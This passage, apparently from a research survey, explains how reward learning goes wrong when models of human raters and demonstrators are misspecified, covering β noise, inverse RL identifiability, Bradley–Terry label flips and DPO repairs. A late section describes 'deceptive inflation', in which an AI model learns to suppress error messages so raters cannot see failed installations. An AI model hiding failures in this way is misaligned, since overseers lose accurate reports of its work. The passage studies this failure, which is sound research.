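When the reward is unknown, the learner can't estimate β separately from the reward gap, because the formula contains only their product. Someone who is right 73% of the time might have a β of 1 on a gap of 1 point or a β of 0.5 on a gap of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model where the noise varies from one response to another, comparisons alone can't separate the scale of the rewards from the noise. Adding judgements about whether each response clears two fixed thresholds of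 quality makes it possible to separate them.

Relative reliability is easier to estimate when many people judge the same items. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) alternate between estimating each worker's reliability, β, from the current reward estimates and re-estimating the rewards with more weight on the reliable workers. A worker who tends to pick the worse option gets a negative β, so the learner treats each of their choices as evidence for the option they rejected.

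Shejole and colleagues tested their method on about 250,000 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a standard method that treats all workers alike. The gain was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until spammers made up 44% of the workforce, the standard method lost much more accuracy than theirs did. In simulations without hostile workers, however, estimating a β for each worker slightly reduced accuracy when data were sparse.

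Which of two faces is older has a correct answer, but which of two chatbot replies is better may not, so a low β for chatbot comparisons can mean something other than carelessness. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) fitted one shared reward function to 42,306 comparisons, which they built from people's scores for language model answers, and let β depend on each person's characteristics. The estimated β was higher for people somewhat familiar with language models and for those aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline groups. It was lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. Because everyone shares one reward function in this model, a group whose preferences differ from the majority's can also look unreliable, and the learner will then give that group's views less weight.

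*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses comparisons labelled by several people to estimate each person's pattern of errors together with a hidden "true" preference. It has a similar weakness, since such a preference may not exist where people disagree because their tastes differ.

Reliability can also vary from answer to answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias influenced a choice, and lowers β from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. The estimate depends on the answer the person chose, so an answer that avoids the bias keeps almost full weight, even on a tricky question. In the main tests, three out of four labels followed the bias, so a learner that treated the labels as reliable would have adopted it. Training with the adjusted β made the final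 model choose the unbiased response more often. The method needed information beyond those labels, which came from the language model's judgement and a validation set with 20 labelled examples per bias.

In principle, a learner could also estimate how reliable someone's demonstrations are relative to their comparisons, since both reflect the same reward function. Baur and colleagues note that their method could infer such noise parameters, but set them by hand in their experiments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the effect of a wrong β depends on both the size of the error and the number of demonstrations, and leaves inferring β to future work.

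Even a separate β for each modality may be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that people who demonstrate a task without guidance may attend to some features and neglect others. Its learner therefore uses a separate β for each feature, and different values after the robot has directed the person's attention to the neglected features. The values were tuned on simulated feedback, so it is uncertain how well they describe real demonstrators.

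## Demonstrations and wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

A lower β allows for more random slips, but many errors in demonstrations are not random. People who steer a machine badly tend to make the same mistakes each time, so the learner must account for which mistakes they make as well as how often. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, relies on a model of the demonstrator, an assumption about how someone with given wishes would act.

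### Why demonstrating is hard

A demonstrator has to decide what to do at every step and then get a machine to do it. Hong and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't know a robot arm's controls may move it somewhere they didn't intend, and the learner then infers the wrong goal. They also collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. The learner had to infer the pad's location from these flights, so if it assumed the players flew well, it could easily place the pad too close to the middle.

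Demonstrators also forget, overlook things and get better with practice. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models behaviour that looks irrational as the result of imperfect memory. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for uncertain or suboptimal people assumed that their behaviour stays the same over time, which poorly describes a novice who is still improving.

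Sometimes the demonstrator is right and the learner lacks information the demonstrator used. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment because of how the patient looks, which nobody wrote down. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a near-optimal decision can then look like a mistake and lead the learner to infer a misleading reward function. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal.

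### How a short-sighted demonstrator misleads the learner

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example of a person in a grid world with one reward nearby and another further away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so the further reward never affects their decision.

To put numbers on a simplified version, suppose the near reward is 2 steps away and worth 1 point, while the far reward is 6 steps away and worth 4. Steps cost nothing. The person walks to the near reward. The learner knows what the near reward is worth, and it starts by giving equal probability to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points for the far one. It assumes that the person took both rewards into account and has a β of 1. If the far reward is worth v points, the formula gives

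P(person goes to the near reward) = e / (e + e^v)

| Value of the far reward | Chance of going near, according to the learner | Learner's belief after 1 demonstration | After 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 44% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 4 (the truth) | 5% | 3% | 0.0001% |

After a single demonstration, the learner's average estimate for the far reward drops from 2 points to 0.95, so the robot goes to the near reward and loses 3 points. Without any demonstration, it would have gone to the far reward and lost nothing. Fitting a lower β would only make the learner move towards the wrong answer more slowly.

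A learner that knew the person planned four steps ahead would do better. That person would go to the near reward no matter what the far one was worth, so the demonstration contains no information about the far reward and the learner's estimate stays at 2.

### When a bias helps the learner

Chan and colleagues compared how much a demonstrator's bias impairs reward learning with how much misreading that bias does. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation in which a planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then picks the best one. They changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner, including optimistic and short-sighted ones like those that Ghosal and colleagues simulated. The learner had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates in small, randomly generated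 worlds.

A learner that assumed the standard formula with a β of 10 for everyone did far worse than one with the right model of each bias. It could do worse than a learner that ignored the demonstrations, as in the example above. The loss in performance from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in performance between biases when the learner modelled them correctly.

With enough data, a learner that knew a person's bias could learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. This was true for at least one strength of every kind of bias except loss aversion. With the two rewards, for example, a far-sighted person walks to the far one whether the near one is worth 0 points or 3. A short-sighted person walks to the near one only if it is worth something, so the learner can tell from their behaviour whether it is.

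Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify their reward function. Those who planned five steps ahead revealed 0.8 bits, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing. The most far-sighted drivers merged between two other cars under all four reward functions, whereas short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed revealed this by going off the road to overtake.

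Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If someone always takes the better of two routes, their choices show which is better but not by how much. If they err according to the formula with a known β, how often they take the worse route shows how much better the other one is.

These benefits depend on the learner knowing the bias, though an approximate model of it was often good enough to beat the standard formula. In many cases the model needed only the right type of bias, not the right strength, and one model of short-sightedness could stand in for another. This is encouraging because designers can guess that people are short-sighted much more easily than they can measure how short-sighted they are. But Chan and colleagues simulated all their demonstrators and gave each a single bias, whereas real people have several at once. They also suggest that people could be trained to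 demonstrate short-sightedly so that the robot learns more, but they did not test this.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from biases

Knowing the demonstrator's bias is valuable, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both the bias and the reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

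They describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The learner sees only the policy, p(R). Suppose an owner always walks around the rug. Each of these pairs explains the behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Usually does what serves the owner's wishes | The owner dislikes walking on the rug |
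| Always does the opposite of what the first planner would do | The owner likes walking on the rug |
| Ignores the reward function and follows a fixed routine | The owner has no preferences |
| Takes whatever gives the most reward right now | One point for each move the owner makes, nothing for any other |

Watching the owner in more rooms doesn't necessarily help, because the strange pairs of planner and reward function can explain the new behaviour too. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A robot with no other information therefore can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

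When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies an explanation. Any explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. The last two pairs in the table are only slightly longer than that program because they add only a few instructions to it. The pair with everything reversed is only slightly longer than the sensible pair. They argue that the sensible pair is probably longer than the strange pairs in the last two rows, because it also has to specify which of the owner's habits are mistakes.

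This last step is the weakest, and critics have attacked it. The complexity of human psychology doesn't show that the sensible explanation is longer than its rivals. If the sensible explanation is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the explanations built out of the behaviour are slightly longer. Critics also object that the same argument would count against looking for simple laws in physics, because a single law that lists everything that ever happens could also "explain" the universe. Yet physicists seem to do well by looking for simple laws.

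I find the objection less convincing for the reversed pair. 

If the other pair is two bits longer than the sensible one, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit still gives it a one-in-five chance when only the two are compared, and observing more behaviour will not change that.

A more practical reply is that the learner doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. We can assume that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, are the solution. They point out that people must already share some, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. The disagreement is about how much the learner has to assume. A weak assumption rules out crude planners, such as one that always acts against its own goals, but it leaves subtler alternatives,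 such as a person who is sensible about everything except rugs.

Ordinary biases cause the same confusion. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), simulated drivers with limited attention move among cones, parked cars and patches of ice. A learner that assumes unlimited attention can try to explain their driving with a reward for visiting ice. The learner also doesn't know the demonstrator's beliefs. For example, the owner might like the rug but believe that it is slippery. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far such beliefs can be inferred from behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

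### What even a correct model leaves open

Even if the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations, several reward functions will usually fit the data, a problem known as partial identifiability. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under the standard models.

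A perfect demonstrator leaves the learner with the most uncertainty about the reward function. If the owner always takes the best route, the learner can't tell whether the second-best route is worth 9 points or 2. An owner who errs according to the formula reveals how much better one route is than another, but the learner still can't detect two kinds of change to the reward function. The first is potential shaping, which changes when reward arrives. For example, the owner might gain points on entering a doorway and lose them, adjusted for discounting, on leaving it. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same.

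Both changes leave the ranking of policies intact, and so do no harm, as long as the robot discounts the future as the demonstrator did and works in an environment that behaves like the demonstrator's. They can do harm if the discounting or the environment differs. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward function that transfers, even if the learner can't identify it fully.

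### What a slightly wrong model can do

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real probability of the person's action to its probability in the learner's model. D is zero when the model is exact.

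Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any D above zero, they can construct a demonstrator for whom the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person picks 1, so the learner infers a preference for high numbers. But the person might prefer low numbers and have a peculiar attraction to a tiny interval around 1. Shrinking the interval makes D as small as we like without changing the learner's conclusion. The interval has to be around the exact action that appears in the data, yet it is so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a number in it.

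Their positive result is a bound on the expected squared error:

E[(error in the reward parameters)²] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters change. Requiring c to be above zero is called strong log-concavity. With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters that fit best, and parameters at a distance d from these fit worse by at least (c/2)·d². The true parameters fit worse than the best ones by at most D, so their squared distance from the best ones can't exceed 2D/c. Hong and colleagues impose the condition on both the person's behaviour and the learner's model, but for this argument it has to hold only for the learner's model, which designers can inspect.

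The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a learner that is wrong about the discount factor (the present value of a point received one step later), they prove that

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − assumed factor) · (1 − real factor))

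With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit on D is 40. At that value, the person's typical action would be about e⁴⁰ times as likely as the learner predicted, so the limit excludes hardly anything.

The experiments are better evidence. In grid worlds with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or overconfident, the reward error grew gradually with D. With the ten Lunar Lander players, Hong and colleagues changed the learner's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of the real players. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as they did so. But that position was the only unknown, so few different reward functions could have explained the same flights.

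### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which wrong assumptions are harmless for every possible reward function, given unlimited demonstrations. They use two standards for harmlessness. The weaker requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

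| Learner's assumption | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and it can fail even when the assumption is true |
| The person follows the formula with β at each step (the Boltzmann model) | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most common | Only a wrong β |

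The optimality model treats everything the person does as one of the best options, so it doesn't allow for mistakes. The Boltzmann model only needs the person to choose the best action more often than any other. Suppose the owner picks the best of the three routes across the room, worth 10, 9 and 2 points, 80% of the time and otherwise clicks on one of the others at random. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first route is best, but it also infers that the other two are equally good because the owner picks them equally often. If something later blocks the best route, the robot has no reason to prefer the route worth 9 to the one worth 2.

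A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the learned rewards. It caused harm in the previous section because the learner had little data and couldn't rescale the rewards freely.

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can take 1 point now, or give up 90 points now and receive 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.90, the investment is worth 0.90 × 100 − 90 = 0, so they take the point. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 5, and investing is better. To someone with a factor of 0.90, this investment is exactly as attractive as one that takes no points and returns none. A learner that assumes 0.95 could therefore infer that the investment returns nothing, and never discover that the real one is worth making. With larger stakes, a much smaller error causes the same problem. For example, factors of 0.900 and 0.901 are different enough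 if the person must give up 900,000 points to receive 1,000,000.

A wrong belief about how the world works can even reverse the reward a learner infers. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right moves right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another takes away 1 point for moving straight right but gives 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so people with either reward function would go right. On a dry floor, where the person moves straight right every time, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it. A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator believed the floor was slippery can't tell which of the two it should learn.

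Skalse and Abate (2024) found that with any error in the discount factor or in the assumed workings of the environment, however small, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. This distance is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results.

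### Why the hopeful and pessimistic results are compatible

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and their condition implies that changing the reward parameters always changes the predicted behaviour. The real and empty investments break this condition because they produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.90. The linear bound therefore doesn't apply to the cases behind the pessimistic theorem about discounting.

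Hong and colleagues also measure the error in a learned reward function differently from Skalse and Abate. If someone barely cares about the rug, a tiny change in their behaviour can make a slight dislike look like a slight liking. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, but Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible because it reverses the ranking of behaviours. Skalse and Abate show that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a good result after small disturbances of this kind, at least when the learner considers reward functions of every shape. The ranking is the better measure for a robot that will act on the learned reward function, although reversing it does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent.

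One odd reward function is enough to break the guarantee Skalse and Abate look for, but they acknowledge that the result may change if the designer can exclude such functions. For example, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best if only one transition in the environment carries any reward.

Much therefore depends on which reward functions the learner can choose from. The optimistic results seem a reasonable guide when it only has to find a few weights on features that visibly affect what people do. The pessimistic results are harder to dismiss when the learner can assign any reward to any transition, as a large neural network more or less can, because many reward functions will then explain the same demonstrations.

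### When the demonstrator had other options

A learner can also be wrong about the choice set, meaning the options the person could have demonstrated. Freedman and colleagues divide these errors into five classes, according to whether the best option was available to the person and whether the learner's choice set omits options, adds options or does both. They measure regret relative to a learner with the correct choice set, so regret is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

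| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The learner's choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The values for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the person's choice set with the learner's turns a case of A1 into a case of A2. The person gives the same demonstration either way, since the best option is in both sets, so one mistake increases regret by as much as the other reduces it. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both versions of every such pair are equally likely. Designers can't rely on this cancellation unless their errors are balanced in the same way.

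The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Suppose furniture leaves the owner only two ways to cross the room, one with four steps on the rug and one with seven, and the owner takes the first. The learner's set of possible routes omits the seven-step route and wrongly includes routes with one step on the rug or none. The owner's route has the most rug of any in that set, so the learner infers that the owner likes rugs. If the set had included the seven-step route, the owner's choice would have been at least some evidence to the contrary.

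Most of these choice sets were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that real people might have. In a grid world with lava, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner treated the goal as one feature among others and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The demonstrated route was long and crossed some lava, and the learner drew the wrong conclusions about both route length and lava, resulting in a regret of 0.666.

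Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers favour large choice sets, which make the disastrous B3 error less likely. That seems sensible for a single demonstration, which is what they simulated in each case. With many demonstrations, an added option can become dangerous too. In the earlier example with ten routes, the locked door was a B2 error, and after 90 demonstrations it had made the learner almost certain of the wrong reward function.

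### How far the results carry over to other feedback

The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe affects every kind of feedback, since a person who always says the opposite of what they mean could produce any set of comparisons or instructions. But the assumption needed to avoid it is much easier to accept for some kinds than for others. For example, it is safer to assume that people usually pick the video they prefer than that they usually steer a lander where they want it to go.

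Comparisons also avoid some planning biases. Someone who watches a finished landing doesn't have to predict gravity's effect, so a false belief about it needn't affect their answer. Short-sightedness can still affect it if they give too little weight to what happens late in the video. Corrections and stop signals are more like demonstrations in this respect, because the person has to predict what the robot will do next.

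The linear bound should transfer well to comparisons. Its proof uses only the probabilities of the person's choices. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the formula for the probability of choosing one trajectory over another has the shape the proof needs, provided the pairs vary enough to reveal every weight. The grid example, in which going up becomes best, then worse, then best again, depends on planning over several steps, and comparing two finished trajectories doesn't require that planning.

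Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but a learner that assumes the wrong choice set can also misread other kinds of feedback where the options are implied. For example, if a person pushes a robot weakly because they can't reach it properly, the learner may infer that they wanted only a small change.

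## Pairwise comparisons

People who compare two finished trajectories don't have to plan or control the agent, but they still make mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends on which pairs people misjudge and whether their errors are consistently biased in the same direction.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options, the choice formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

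P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If rewards are scaled so that β equals 1, the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A to B equals A's reward minus B's. For example, if people prefer A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.20. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

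Enough comparisons can correct for mistakes that follow this model. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in reward between any two trajectories, provided that people see the trajectories in full and err as the model predicts. If people make mistakes that the model doesn't predict, the inferred rewards may stay wrong no matter how many comparisons are collected.

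### What random flips do to order and strength

Suppose that after a person has made up their mind, a slip reverses the recorded answer with probability ε. If the person prefers A with probability p, the share of recorded answers in favour of A is

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so A still looks better than B, but by less than half as much.

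Subtracting one half from both sides explains why the order survives:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the majority option in each pair stays the same. At 50% every pair splits evenly, and above 50% the order reverses.

Strength has no such protection. The table gives the gap that a learner would infer from each pair if it didn't know about the flips:

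| True gap | Prefer the better option | Inferred gap with 20% flips | Inferred gap with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Flipped labels change the relative sizes of reward gaps as well as their scale, because large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones. The observed share can never exceed 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate, so with 20% flips no gap can look larger than 1.39.

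This matters when a robot has to weigh risks. Suppose A is 5 points better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. The robot can have B for certain, or gamble on a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C. On average the gamble is worth 1.5 points more than C, while B is worth 1 point more. A learner trained on comparisons of A with B and B with C, with 20% of the answers flipped, infers gaps of 1.36 and 0.57. The gamble then seems worth 0.48 more than C, against 0.57 for B, so the robot turns down the gamble even though it ranks A, B and C correctly.

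Flips also make the order harder to find. For close pairs, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of answers the learner needs by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Flips on close pairs and flips on any pair

Errors that fall mostly on close pairs roughly fit the Bradley–Terry model, and more such errors are equivalent to a lower β. Flipping labels uniformly at random affects easy pairs as often as close ones. For a pair with a score gap of 5, the wrong answer has a 0.7% chance under the model, but flipping 20% of labels raises that to about 20%.

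No reward function can fully explain comparisons in which some labels have been flipped at random. Suppose A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's, and B's is 2.2 higher than C's. If 20% of labels are flipped, the comparisons of A with B and B with C imply that A's reward is 2.09 higher than C's, while direct comparisons of A with C imply a difference of only 1.34.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, simulated both kinds of error in a task where a robot arm has to press a button. When the errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, an existing method succeeded 72% of the time. With uniform flips, another existing method succeeded 16% of the time at a flip rate of 10% and 2% of the time at 15%. The methods and the length of training also differed, so the type of error may not fully explain the gap. But the fall from 16% to 2% occurred with a single method, at flip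 rates far below 50%. The 50% limit assumes enough answers to reveal the majority on every pair, and a learner with fewer answers can fail at much lower flip rates.

### Damage and repair in language models

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. Researchers usually study the damage from noise by deliberately flipping extra labels. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward measures how much more likely training has made that answer.

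One repair puts the flip formula into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises −log p for each recorded choice, where p is the probability the model gives to that choice. The repaired version is

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The model no longer has to lower its own p to account for the flips. Wang and colleagues work backwards from the distorted reward gap to the original, and derive a loss that differs from this one only by a constant. In the example above, their correction turns the gap of 1.05 back into 2.20.

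The repair also changes which pairs influence training most. Ordinary training pushes hardest on pairs where the model strongly favours the rejected answer. If the model favours that answer by 5 points, the push is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The repaired loss, with an ε of 20%, reduces it to 0.02. This protects the model from flipped labels, but it could also prevent correct labels from fixing the model's confident mistakes.

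Wang and colleagues use a single ε for the whole dataset, while *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets it vary from pair to pair. A small second model, trained alternately with the main one, estimates ε for each pair from features such as answer length. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed.

The table shows win rates, or how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. Each cell lists the win rate for ordinary DPO first, then for the repaired version.

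| Study | Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 67% / 67% | 56% / 67% | 64% / 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 87% / 89% | 30% / 83% | 27% / 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | – | 63% / 65% | 56% / 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | – | 46% / 61% | 35% / 59% |
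| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, HH (dialogue) | 85% / 91% | 80% / 90% | 70% / 86% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR (summaries) | 72% / 86% | 65% / 85% | 56% / 77% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, HH (dialogue) | 75% / 83% | 68% / 81% | 58% / 73% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR (summaries) | 74% / 85% | 65% / 83% | 55% / 71% |

Ordinary DPO declined gradually in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but on HH_Golden, flipping just 10% of the labels cut its win rate from 87% to 34%. The model still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model writes after training. Conversely, with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the small Pythia model ranked only 52% of test pairs correctly, close to guessing, yet its win rate was 64%.

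The repair by Xu and colleagues may look better here than it would with real mistakes. On UltraFeedback, the repaired Pythia model ranked 67% of pairs correctly with 10% of pairs flipped and 71% with 40% flipped. This improvement suggests that the errors were easy to spot. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair that scored above a threshold on a simple formula based on features of the answers. They made the repair harder by letting it use only the answers' lengths, but human carelessness is probably less regular than any such formula. A learned pattern of flips could also be a real preference. If people judge long answers by different standards, the repair may treat that preference as an error and remove it.

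Wang and colleagues flipped labels in datasets that already contained some noise, and they attribute the repair's gains without added flips to that noise. The noise explains at most part of those gains. On TL;DR with the Llama model and no added flips, the repair raised the win rate from 72% to 86%, but IPO, a method designed to prevent overfitting rather than correct flips, reached 87%. The repair wasn't always the best option with many flips either. With 40% of labels flipped on the same data, it scored 77%, while a rival method called Dr.DPO scored 83%.

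Wang and colleagues prove that when the flip rate is unknown, guessing too high is safe, but their proof assumes that without flips everyone would prefer the same answer. If people are really split 74 to 26 and there are no flips, a learner that assumes 20% flips will infer a split of 90 to 10. If more than 80% of people agree, the learner's best-fitting gap is infinite. The order is still right, so this may not matter for questions with a correct answer, but on matters of taste the learner would treat a large majority as unanimous.

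### Convincing mistakes and hidden failures

Assuming a single flip rate below 50% does not protect against a wrong answer that persuades most people. Suppose a careful rater would prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, but the wrong one is written well enough to reverse 60% of the verdicts. Only 42% of the recorded verdicts then favour the correct answer, and the learner infers a gap of −0.32. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 20% changes the gap to −0.55, which favours the wrong answer more strongly. The version with a separate ε for each pair could in principle detect the problem, but an answer's length is a poor indicator of whether it is misleading.

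Training on such labels makes persuasive wrong answers more common, which gives raters more chances to fall for them. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited time or see only part of what happened.

Their own analysis concerns raters who see only part of what happens. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages, while the rater sees only the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0, and that half of all attempts fail. Installing openly is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

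When a hidden attempt fails, the log is empty, just as it would be if the assistant had never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values it at −1.2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (6 − 1.2)/2, or 2.4 points, and the assistant learns to do it, even if raters make a million comparisons. A rater would prefer openness only if they put the chance of a concealed failure above two thirds.

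Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion also causes a problem, which they call overjustification. If raters assume that a silent assistant has done nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

A learner can do better if it knows what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour. A learner with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the comparisons could not show how much the rater minded the suppression.

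### What people judge when they compare

Raters who see everything and make no slips can still mislead a learner that is wrong about their standard. The learner may assume that they add up the reward within each clip when they are judging the decisions, as with the two clips of the speeding car. Knox and colleagues call their measure of decision quality regret too, but here it means the reward that the decisions in a clip lose compared with the best possible decisions from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

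regret of a clip = value of its start − (reward within the clip + value of its end)

The value of a position is the reward that the best behaviour would earn from there. Two clips each show the robot taking three steps in the room, off the rug. In one it walks towards the far side by the best route, and in the other it walks directly away from the far side. Both clips total −3 points, so a learner that adds up rewards predicts that people will have no preference between them. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second, because walking away wastes three steps and the robot needs three more to undo them.

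In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, the regret model predicted people's answers only slightly better than the summed-reward model. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between clips of a van making deliveries on a grid. The regret model gave their actual answers an average probability of about 57% (geometric mean), compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing.

When there were few comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model, but both models did well with many comparisons. However, Knox and colleagues had gathered a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced vans that did worse than vans moving at random.

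Summed rewards can also leave out information that the learner needs, even if people follow that standard perfectly. If the clips are equally long, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the differences between their totals. In the room with the rug, though, each step off the rug would then earn 1 point instead of losing 1, and the robot would do best to walk around forever without reaching the far side. Regret avoids this problem because adding the points changes which decisions are good.

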